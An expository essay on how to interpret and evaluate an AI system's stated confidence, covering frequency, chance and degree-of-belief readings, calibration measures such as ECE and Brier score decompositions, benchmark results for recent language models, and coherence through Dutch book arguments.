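# What an AI system's stated confidence should mean: matching outcome frequencies, or being a coherent degree of belief

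## What a stated confidence could be a measure of

An AI system's stated confidence is the probability it reports for a claim, or for its own answer being right. Weather forecasts have included such probabilities for decades, and language models will now give one for almost anything a user asks about. Suppose a language model gives a probability of 70 per cent to rain in London tomorrow, to a patient's skin lesion being malignant, and to the Danube being longer than the Dnieper. The standard for judging whether 70 per cent is a good number differs from case to case.

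Researchers hold an AI system's stated confidence to two standards, calibration and coherence. Calibration requires, for example, that 70 per cent of the claims given 70 per cent confidence are true. Coherence requires that a single probability distribution could produce all the system's probabilities. How much either standard matters depends on what the stated confidence is supposed to measure.

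### Frequency, chance and degree of belief

A relative frequency is the share of a class of cases in which an outcome occurs. The class may be finite, such as the 200 lesions of a certain kind that a clinic examined last year, of which 140 were malignant. It may also be an imagined endless series, in which case the probability is the limit that the share would approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a problem with each version. A coin tossed only once has a finite frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Using the limit avoids this problem, but nobody can observe an endless series, and any finite run of results is compatible with any limit.

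Both versions also need a reference class, the group of cases to count. The patient belongs to the class of people with lesions of that diameter, the class of people of that age, and the class of people whom a doctor thought worth referring. The share of malignant lesions will differ between these classes, and the idea of frequency does not determine which class to use. Richard von Mises, who built a frequency theory in the first half of the twentieth century, accepted this consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" had no meaning when it referred to a single person.

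The statistician Philip Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, calls theories of this kind "groupist", because they make probability a property of groups, and contrasts them with "individualist" theories. Ordinary probability statements are often ambiguous between the two. In the standard meteorological reading, a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow means that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in 30 per cent of cases, although the forecast sounds like a statement about tomorrow alone. Dawid recounts a survey in which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast meant. Some took it as the share of meteorologists who expected rain, and others as the amount of rain that would fall.

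Chance is the probability that a single event has in the world itself, whatever anyone believes. The usual example is the decay of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of happening within a year. Philosophers disagree about what chances are. Karl Popper took them to be dispositions of a physical set-up, while David Lewis took them to be the probabilities in the best overall theory of the universe. Philosophers also disagree about whether a deterministic world could contain chances other than 0 and 1, so it is an open question whether rain tomorrow could have a chance of 0.7 in this sense.

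A stated confidence in the river claim cannot be a measure of physical chance. The Danube is longer by several hundred kilometres and nothing that happens tomorrow will change that, so the chance that it is longer is 1. The lesion's cells are likewise already malignant or benign when the system receives the photograph. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates the point with a coin that someone has flipped and covered with a hand. Because the coin has already landed, "50 per cent" describes the speaker's ignorance of how it landed.

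A degree of belief, or credence, measures how strongly an agent believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the idea in the 1920s and 1930s, tied it to the prices at which the agent would bet. On this reading, the 70 per cent makes sense in all three cases, because an agent can be unsure about settled facts as well as open ones. Two forecasters can also give different probabilities for the same rain without either making an error, since they may have different information. The weakness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is that belief on its own lacks "an analogue of truth", a standard for judging one set of credences better than another by how the world is. Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties credence to known chance, is one attempt to connect credence to the world.

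| Claim at 70 per cent | As a relative frequency | As a chance | As a degree of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | Rain follows 70 per cent of days like today | The present state of the atmosphere makes rain 0.7 likely | The system is 0.7 confident of rain, on the data it has |
| The lesion is malignant | 70 per cent of lesions with these features are malignant | No such reading: the chance is already 0 or 1 | The system is 0.7 confident of malignancy, on the image it has |
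| The Danube is longer than the Dnieper | 70 per cent of some class of claims or answers are true | No such reading: the chance is 1 | The system is 0.7 confident of the claim, on what it learned in training |

The belief column applies only if the system has beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who ascribe credences to language models mean it literally, and that such credences plausibly exist, though current evidence is inconclusive.

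### The claim and the answer

The frequency entry for the river is vague because no class of rivers fits it. Among all pairs of rivers, the one a speaker happens to name first is the longer about half the time, which has no bearing on the 70 per cent. The natural class is the system's own answers to geography questions at 70 per cent confidence, but the share of those that are right describes the system rather than the Danube.

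Most research on language models makes this change from the start. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, prompt the model for a best guess "and the probability that it is correct". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its own response and asks how confident it is that "the proposed answer is correct". For a yes-or-no question, one can convert between the two forms. A system that is 70 per cent confident in its answer "benign" is 30 per cent confident that the lesion is malignant.

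A system's confidence in its answers can match how often they are right even when its probabilities for an outcome don't match how often that outcome occurs. Suppose the system answers "malignant" with 70 per cent confidence for 100 patients, of whom 90 have cancer, and "benign" with 70 per cent confidence for another 100, of whom 50 have cancer. It is right in 90 cases in the first group and 50 in the second, or 70 per cent overall, so its confidence in its answers matches the frequency. But a doctor needs to know whether its probabilities of cancer match how often patients have it. Those probabilities were 70 and 30 per cent, while the frequencies were 90 and 50 per cent, so the system understated the risk in both groups.

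The conversion fails for an open question. If the system names the Danube as Europe's longest river with 40 per cent confidence, the remaining 60 per cent lies somewhere among the other rivers, and the stated number doesn't show how much of it belongs to the Volga, the right answer. Whether an answer counts as right also depends on the grader. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, checked 200 automatic gradings by hand and found five errors, all of them correct mathematical answers that the software had rejected over formatting. That error rate is low, but it affects any measured frequency of right answers.

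### Three numbers from one language model

Researchers obtain a confidence estimate from a language model in three main ways, only one of which is stated confidence in the strict sense.

Researchers can read the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives 0.8 to "The" and then 0.6 to "Danube", the answer gets 0.48. Because products shrink as answers grow longer, many studies take the geometric mean instead, which here is the square root of 0.48, or about 0.69. Both figures concern which words come next, and neither is directly a probability that the Danube is longer. For example, the answer "Danube" without the article would take some of the probability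 even though it means the same thing. A variant called P(True) gets closer to the claim. The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true".

Another way to get a confidence from a model is to ask for it. The model then writes "70%" as it writes any other text, so the figure is different from the model's probability of producing those particular digits. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports evidence that the written figure does not simply restate the token probabilities. A linear readout of the model's internal state just before the answer explained about 20 per cent of the variance in the confidence the model later wrote, while a readout of its state just after the answer explained about 75 per cent. The paper concludes that the model evaluates how well the question and answer fit together,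 in a computation distinct from the one that produced the answer.

The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Keeling and Street give the example of a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, from which a researcher would infer a confidence of about 95 per cent. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) defines the confidence in a main answer c₀ as the share of the answers c₀, c₁, …, c_K that match it, with a second model judging which answers mean the same. Sample agreement is more closely related to token probability than to the written figure, because sampling draws on the same token probabilities. It also depends on the sampling settings. If the model always picks its most probable token, every sample agrees and the confidence is 100 per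 cent whatever the question.

The three can differ widely for the same question. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average written confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability on the same items. Token probability can also change greatly with the text before the answer. Kim and Kang changed only that text, keeping each answer fixed, across five open models and four sets of questions. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

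A model's stated confidence can also be inconsistent with its choices. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and separately offered them a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, which is better than passing when p exceeds two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but passed in 26.8 per cent of those cases. The models date from 2024 and have at most 7 billion parameters, and larger systems may be more consistent.

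It is less clear which readout is the most informative. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones much better than written confidence did. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse with three extra samples per question. Written confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 95 per cent of the time, and agreement did so about 78 per cent of the time. The two models tested made only nine and eight errors on 100 questions, so the comparison rests on little data. Still, in six of those 17 errors all the samples agreed on the wrong answer, as would happen if a model had learned a falsehood and repeated it.

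*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that people and downstream software have access to the generated text but not the probabilities behind it. The written confidence therefore most needs a standard.

### Scoring a stated probability

The most common overall score for such figures, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. If it rains, the lesion proves benign, and the Danube is the longer river, the squared gaps are 0.3² = 0.09, 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.3² = 0.09, which average about 0.22.

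Squaring the gap has a purpose. Take a forecaster who holds a probability of 0.7 for rain and considers what number r to report. By the forecaster's own lights the expected score is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

Suppose a forecaster is 70 per cent sure of a claim and is scored by the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, the lowest possible, while reporting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they hold. The unsquared gap is not proper. Its expected value for a report r is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1, so the same forecaster would get the best expected score by claiming certainty.

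The same algebra works when 0.7 is a frequency. If rain follows 70 per cent of days like today and the forecaster must give the same number for all those days, 0.7 earns the best average score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe properness this way, as a reward for matching the true frequencies. The Brier score therefore cannot be used to choose between the two standards, because it can be read as rewarding either honest belief or accurate frequency.

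The Brier score also rewards discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, sample agreement had about twice the calibration error of verbal confidence but still earned the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The study had converted verbal confidence from labels such as "fairly confident" into numbers and adjusted them. The models were right on 28 per cent of these questions, and verbal confidence stayed near that average, so its calibration error was lower but it did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

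### Three possible demands

One could require only that the system's stated confidences match outcome frequencies. This requirement applies to a collection of claims, and an outsider can check it by tallying how many turn out to be true. The system might meet it across all the questions people ask and still give 70 per cent to the Dnieper when a user reverses the order of the rivers.

One could instead require only that stated confidences be coherent. A system that puts 70 per cent on the Danube being longer must then put 30 per cent on its not being longer. But a system could meet this requirement without its confidences matching the facts, for example by putting 70 per cent on one falsehood after another and 30 per cent on each of their negations.

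One could also require both. The 70 per cent on the Danube would then have to fit with everything else the system would state about the two rivers and belong to a set of claims of which seven in ten are true.

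## Calibration to outcome frequencies

Written as a formula, calibration requires that, for every confidence p that a system states,

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p.

The left side is the probability that an answer is correct, given that the system stated confidence p in it. When the system forecasts an event such as rain, "correct" means the event happened.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers estimate this probability by counting right answers. Systems rarely state exactly the same confidence often enough to do this for each number, so researchers group nearby confidences into bins. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, did this for forecasts of real events, using 300 yes-or-no questions on topics including sport and politics. The questions came from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on such questions, and the benchmark is called KalshiBench.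 All the questions resolved after 1 October 2025, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a probability that each event would happen.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| 10–20% | 32 | 15% | 19% |
| 20–30% | 42 | 25% | 33% |
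| 30–40% | 31 | 36% | 35% |
| 40–50% | 36 | 44% | 33% |
| 50–60% | 34 | 57% | 35% |
| 60–70% | 29 | 64% | 72% |
| 70–80% | 24 | 75% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 16 | 85% | 69% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 70% |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the average forecast. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean events happened less often than the system forecast. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts were too extreme at both ends. Events it forecast as very unlikely happened 19 per cent of the time, and events it forecast as nearly certain failed to happen 30 per cent of the time.

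The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and frequency, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |a_b − c_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers, c_b is their average confidence and a_b is the share that were correct. For the forecasts above it is 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The root-mean-square version squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which gives 0.14 here. Squaring makes large gaps count for more. If a system is perfectly calibrated on nine tenths of its answers but states 100 per cent on the remaining tenth and gets them all wrong, its ECE is only 0.10, while its root-mean-square error is 0.32.

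Both numbers depend on the bins. Suppose a system states 90 per cent confidence on half its answers and gets 50 per cent of them right, then states 50 per cent on the other half and gets 90 per cent of them right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, its ECE is 0.4. With a single bin, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Nel used ten bins of equal width. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts the answers by confidence and puts 50 in each bin, which avoids nearly empty bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

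Small samples also make calibration hard to judge. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts an approximate 95 per cent error bar of 1.96√(a(1 − a)/n) on each bin, where a is the observed frequency and n is the number of events. Of the 20 events that Claude Opus 4.5 rated above 90 per cent likely, 70 per cent happened, plus or minus 20 points by this formula, so the overconfidence there is probably real. Of the 16 events it rated between 80 and 90 per cent likely, 69 per cent happened, plus or minus 23 points, which is compatible with perfect calibration.

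Random variation also raises the ECE, because a gap in either direction counts as positive. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 20 answers at 70 per cent confidence, the share of correct answers will differ from 70 per cent by 8 percentage points on average. With 2,000 answers, the average difference is less than 1 point.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent, but twenty forecasts about seats in one election may all fail because of the same polling error. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised this concern in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), where he argued that surveys designed to produce calibration curves are useless unless one considers how the questions are connected.

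### Calibration and refinement

A system that states 70 per cent confidence in every answer, and is right 70 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that the same is possible at any level of accuracy. If a system always states its overall accuracy as its confidence, every answer falls into one bin, confidence equals accuracy in that bin, and the calibration error is zero. But because the stated confidence is the same for every answer, it doesn't help users decide which answers to double-check.

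Now take a system that gets the same 70 of 100 questions right but states 90 per cent on 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 50 per cent on the other 50, of which 25 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and much more useful. The Brier score shows the difference. For a group of answers that all have confidence p, of which a share a are right, the score is

a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = (p − a)² + a(1 − a).

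The term (p − a)² is the squared calibration gap. The term a(1 − a) does not depend on p, and it is largest when half the answers in the group are right and zero when all or none are. Averaging each term over the groups, weighted by size, splits the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part. A system has good refinement if grouping its answers by stated confidence produces some groups that are mostly right and others that are mostly wrong.

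| Confidence on the two halves | ECE | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 100% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The system in the last row is 10 points overconfident throughout, but it still has a better Brier score than the one that always states 70 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored better on the Kalshi questions than a better-calibrated constant forecast would have. Its Brier score of 0.227 splits into about 0.020 for calibration and 0.207 for refinement. Since 121 of the 300 events happened, a forecaster who always stated 40 per cent would have been almost perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.241.

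A system can also rank its answers usefully even when its stated probabilities are far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave probabilities that it would solve each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The probabilities averaged 62 per cent, but it solved only nine conjectures, or 10 per cent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50 per cent every time. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The model's AUROC was 0.71, and random numbers would give 0.5. It solved two of the 42 conjectures to which it gave probabilities of 50 to 59 per cent, and three of the eight to which it gave 80 to 89 per cent. A mathematician could therefore use the probabilities to choose which conjectures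 to try first, though the ranking is uncertain because there were only nine successes.

Calibration error does not measure accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that has zero calibration error because it answers every question wrongly and states 0 per cent confidence each time.

Rewarding a system for low calibration error on a limited number of answers can make it less honest. Seidenfeld showed that a calibration score is improper in the short run, because it gives forecasters an incentive to use frequencies from a larger and more predictable class than the relevant one. In the example, if a system believes 90 per cent for 50 answers and 50 per cent for the other 50, and reports those beliefs, it should expect an ECE of about 4.5 percentage points from random variation. If it instead states 70 per cent for all 100, it should expect about 3.3 points,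 because random variation averages out more over the larger group.

### The reference class of a single answer

The system that always states 70 per cent might answer 50 questions on history, getting 45 right, and 50 on medicine, getting 25 right. A patient who asks it whether two drugs are safe together gets an answer with 70 per cent confidence. That matches the system's overall accuracy, but half of its medical answers are wrong. The patient should prefer a stated confidence of 50 per cent, because the subject of the question is relevant to whether the answer is right.

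The same reasoning applies within medicine. Perhaps the system was right on 8 of 10 questions about drug interactions and on 3 of 10 questions about patients over 80. If this patient is 85, the question belongs to both classes, and the system may never have answered another question that belongs to both. Hans Reichenbach, who developed a frequency theory of probability in the 1930s and 1940s, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His advice doesn't settle this case, because neither class contains the other. The narrowest possible class contains only this answer, so its frequency of right answers is 0 or 1.

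The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the probability of a single case is never just a frequency. *"Mises Redux" — Redux* (1997) gives fifteen of his arguments against equating probabilities with frequencies in finite classes. One is that frequencies in a class of n members can only be multiples of 1/n, so an answer in a class of ten could not have a 0.75 probability of being correct, however reliable the system is. Another is that frequencies can differ from probabilities by chance, as when a fair coin lands heads six times in ten.

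A frequentist can reply that every probability is relative to a class. The answer then has a probability of 0.5 as a medical answer and 0.8 as an answer about drug interactions, and it has no probability apart from a class. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Hájek objects that this leaves people without guidance, since the patient needs one number to decide whether to take the drugs. He also argues that the problem isn't peculiar to frequency theories, because any account of probability specific enough to guide decisions has to settle which features of a case matter. An account that requires only coherence avoids the problem by allowing the patient almost any number.

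Hájek's arguments concern what a probability is. Someone could accept all of them and still test a system against frequencies, reasoning that frequencies are evidence about how much to trust its answers. The tester would still have to choose which classes of answers to check. Matta and colleagues show that this choice must be restricted, since any system that makes mistakes is miscalibrated on the class of its own wrong answers, unless it gave them all 0 per cent confidence. Nobody can identify that class before knowing the right answers, so miscalibration on it is not a fault in the system.

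### Calibration in many groups at once

Computer scientists have proposed testing many classes together instead of choosing one. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the condition in *Multicalibration* (2018). They fix a large collection of groups, which may overlap, and require that for each group S and each confidence p,

P(correct | stated confidence = p, answer in S) ≈ p.

Each group must be one that a program of limited size can recognise from the information available before the outcome. "Medical questions about people over 80" qualifies, but "questions that the system gets wrong" normally doesn't.

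The paper also gives a procedure for meeting the condition. It finds a group and a stated confidence where the gap exceeds some tolerance, moves those confidences by the size of the gap, and repeats until no such group remains. For the system that always states 70 per cent, this means raising the history answers to 90 and lowering the medical answers to 50. Each correction reduces the Brier score by the share of answers it affects times the squared gap. That is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 for each subject, which takes the score from 0.21 to 0.17. The procedure must end, because every correction lowers the score by at least some minimum amount and the score cannot fall below zero. The difficult step is searching a very large collection of groups for one with a gap.

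On this approach, if the system gives its answer about the two drugs 60 per cent confidence, then 60 per cent of its medical answers at that confidence should be right, and so should 60 per cent of its drug-interaction answers at that confidence. These conditions don't conflict, because each counts only answers with the same stated confidence.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues restated the idea as a test in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021). A tester sees the features of a case and an outcome, which is either the real one or a simulated one drawn at random using the stated probability. The system passes if no tester in a given family does more than slightly better than guessing at telling real outcomes from simulated ones. If the testers also see the stated probability, passing is equivalent to multicalibration. Otherwise, it is equivalent to the weaker condition that average confidence equals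 the outcome frequency in each group. Stronger versions let the testers query the system about other cases or read its code.

Passing the chosen tests doesn't show that the system's number for a particular patient is right. Two systems can both be calibrated on medical answers even if one states 50 per cent for every answer and the other states 80 per cent for answers about doses and 20 per cent for the rest. A patient who asks about a dose then gets 50 per cent from one and 80 per cent from the other. Testing dose questions separately would expose whichever system is wrong about them, but systems that pass that test can still disagree in the same way within a smaller group.

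Similarly, a system can be calibrated on two groups of questions but not on their overlap. Suppose it states 60 per cent confidence in 100 answers about drugs and in 100 answers about children, and 60 in each group are right. Twenty answers belong to both groups, and perhaps only four of those are right. A parent asking about a child's dose would then see 60 per cent confidence when only 20 per cent of such answers are right. The tester could check the overlap separately, but twenty yes-or-no features of a question produce more than a million combinations, and most of them will contain no past answers.

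Even with unlimited data on groups, no test in the collection could determine each answer's probability of being right. If half the answers in the smallest testable group are right, each may have had a probability of 0.5 of being right, or half may have been certain to be right and half certain to be wrong because of features that nobody recorded.

### How well calibrated current models are

The best-known early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the model's ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after the training that made it a chat assistant. Those figures came from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, not from confidence the model stated to a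 user.

Developers have published little since then. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the check as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Most public figures on current models therefore come from outside benchmarks.

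*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most widely used test, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, along with a measure of root-mean-square calibration error. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. According to Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the test, calibration errors were above 80 per cent and accuracy was below 10 per cent at the launch in early 2025. After an update in September 2026, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8 per cent and a calibration error of 39 per cent. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5 and 46.4 per cent, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 per cent. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the model with an error of 51 per cent as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and gives errors of 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro and 47 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

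Much of this improvement could have happened without any change in the models' ability to assess their own reliability. A model that always states 90 per cent has an error of 82 when it is right 8 per cent of the time, and 35 when it is right 55 per cent of the time. Lower average confidence can also reduce the error. Han and colleagues found an error of 34 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, compared with 83 for its predecessor, o1. When they replaced o3's confidences with random numbers, the error was 36. The error also depended on the prompt. On easy school mathematics, where o3 was underconfident, asking it to explain its confidence reduced the error from 24 to 9, although o3 didn't give an explanation.

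Faulty questions and answer keys also inflate the calibration errors, because some of the measured overconfidence is confidence in right answers that the key marks wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam, corrected 1,143 questions and left 689 as uncertain. On the text-only questions, the corrections lowered the calibration error of GPT-5.2 from 45 to 36 and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 40 to 32. On just the items whose question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28.

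The exam is also an unusual reference class, because its organisers accepted a question only if several leading models failed it or, on multiple choice, did no better than chance. A model calibrated on the questions people ordinarily ask would probably look overconfident on these, particularly if it shared the mistakes of the models used to select them. An error of 39 on this exam is therefore poor evidence about a model's calibration elsewhere.

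Nel tested five models on Kalshi questions, which were not selected for being hard for language models. Nel reports an ECE of 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.28 and 0.40 for the other four, with GPT-5.2 the worst, and suggests that extended reasoning harms calibration. GPT-5.2's result looks like a scoring mix-up. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions and gave a number below 50 per cent only once, so it was probably giving its confidence in its own answer. The scoring would then have treated "no, 95 per cent" as a 95 per cent forecast that the event would happen. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly shows it. Nel's figures for confidence in the chosen answer are more reliable, because they count a 5 per cent probability of "yes" as 95 per cent confidence in "no".

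| Model | Right answers | Average confidence in the answer | Wrong when above 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |

All five models were overconfident on average, by 4.5 to 16 percentage points. This overconfidence is substantial, but for the four models other than Claude it is much smaller than their published expected calibration errors suggest.

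Newer models are still overconfident on some tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that they stated a confidence of roughly 80 per cent or more in 120 of their 167 wrong answers. The paper also reports that the models often stated 90 to 100 per cent and were right far less often than that. This second finding is needed to show miscalibration, because a model that states 90 per cent for every answer and is right 90 per cent of the time also makes all its mistakes at 90 per cent. Smaller open models rarely state low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses per question from three of them on a set of training problems, and fewer than 5 per cent of the responses stated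 a confidence below 50 per cent.

The best results come from *ConfidenceBench* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and a human tester had 0.105. Guessing among four options and stating 25 per cent each time gives an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. *ConfidenceBench* describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, though a low Brier score also reflects refinement. It also found that models were underconfident on questions nobody could know the answer to, tending to state 25 per cent even where they were right far more often.

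## Coherence as a standard for degrees of belief

Unlike calibration, coherence can be checked without knowing which of a system's answers were right. The check uses only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the claims. If a system gives 70 per cent to rain in London tomorrow and, in another conversation, 60 per cent to no rain, its probabilities are incoherent whether or not it rains, because they add up to 130 per cent. The traditional account of this error treats probabilities as betting prices.

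### Degrees of belief as prices

Ramsey and de Finetti proposed measuring how strongly an agent believes a claim by the price at which the agent would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who is 70 per cent confident of rain would buy a rain ticket for $0.70 or less and sell one for $0.70 or more. De Finetti took this price as the definition of a personal probability. Ramsey also counted everyday actions as bets, so that a person who walks to the station is betting that the train will run.

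The probability axioms restrict which prices an agent can post together. For any claims A and B:

1. P(A) is at least 0.
2. P(A) = 1 if A must be true.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

It follows that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), because exactly one of A and "not A" is true.

A Dutch book is a set of bets at an agent's own prices that loses the agent money whatever happens. According to de Finetti's theorem, an agent's probabilities for a finite collection of claims are coherent, meaning they satisfy the probability axioms, if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent.

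One half of the proof consists of a losing set of bets for each broken axiom. An agent with a negative price for a ticket would pay someone to take it, and would owe another 1 if the claim came true. An agent who prices a certain truth at 0.90 will sell the ticket for 0.90 and then owe 1. For the third axiom, suppose the agent gives 0.4 to light rain tomorrow, 0.2 to heavy rain and 0.7 to rain of either kind. A bettor buys the first two tickets from the agent for 0.60 and sells the agent the third for 0.70. If it rains, the agent collects 1 on the third ticket and owes 1 on one of the others. If it stays dry, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 0.10 either way. If the agent's price for rain were below 0.60, the bettor would reverse each trade.

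The other half shows that a coherent agent cannot be Dutch booked. If one probability distribution produces all the agent's prices, then under that distribution every ticket costs its expected payoff, and any combination of purchases and sales has an expected profit of zero. A combination that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected profit, so none exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this half to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955. Without it, the danger of a Dutch book would not be a reason to be coherent, because coherent agents might face the same danger.

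### Measuring the sure loss

The system with 0.7 for rain and 0.6 for no rain pays 1.30 for a ticket on each at its stated prices. Exactly one ticket will pay 1, so the system loses 0.30 whether or not it rains. With tickets a hundred times larger it would lose 30, so a comparison between systems has to fix the size of the bets. The convention is a total stake of 1, where the stake on a ticket is the amount it pays if it wins. Half a ticket on each outcome costs 0.65 in total and returns 0.50, so the sure loss is 0.15.

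The same number measures how far the pair is from being coherent. Coherent pairs have the form x and 1 − x. The nearest is 0.55 and 0.45, which requires changing each probability by 0.15. Any other coherent pair requires a larger change to at least one probability. For example, keeping 0.7 for rain means cutting the other probability from 0.6 to 0.3.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the general form of this measure to test language models. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of claim i, and let wᵢ be 1 if the claim is true in outcome w and 0 if it is false. A bettor stakes bᵢ on claim i, with a negative number for a bet against it. The largest profit the bettor can guarantee is

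L(p) = max_b min_w Σ bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum selects the bets that make this profit as large as possible. In the rain example, the best bets are −0.5 on each claim. They earn −0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15 if it rains and 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.15 if it doesn't.

L(p) always equals the distance d from the stated probabilities p to the nearest coherent set q, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. The bettor cannot guarantee a profit above d because a guaranteed profit cannot exceed an expected one. Under the distribution behind q, the expected profit is Σ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most d because the stakes total at most 1 and no gap between qᵢ and pᵢ exceeds d.

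A game against an opponent who picks a probability distribution over the outcomes shows that the bettor can reach d. If the bettor moves second, they put the whole stake on the claim where the opponent's probability differs most from the stated one, and expect to earn that difference. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that minimizes the largest difference, and that minimum is d. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, implies that the bettor can do equally well by moving first. They can therefore choose bets that earn at least d on average against every distribution, and so at least d in every outcome.

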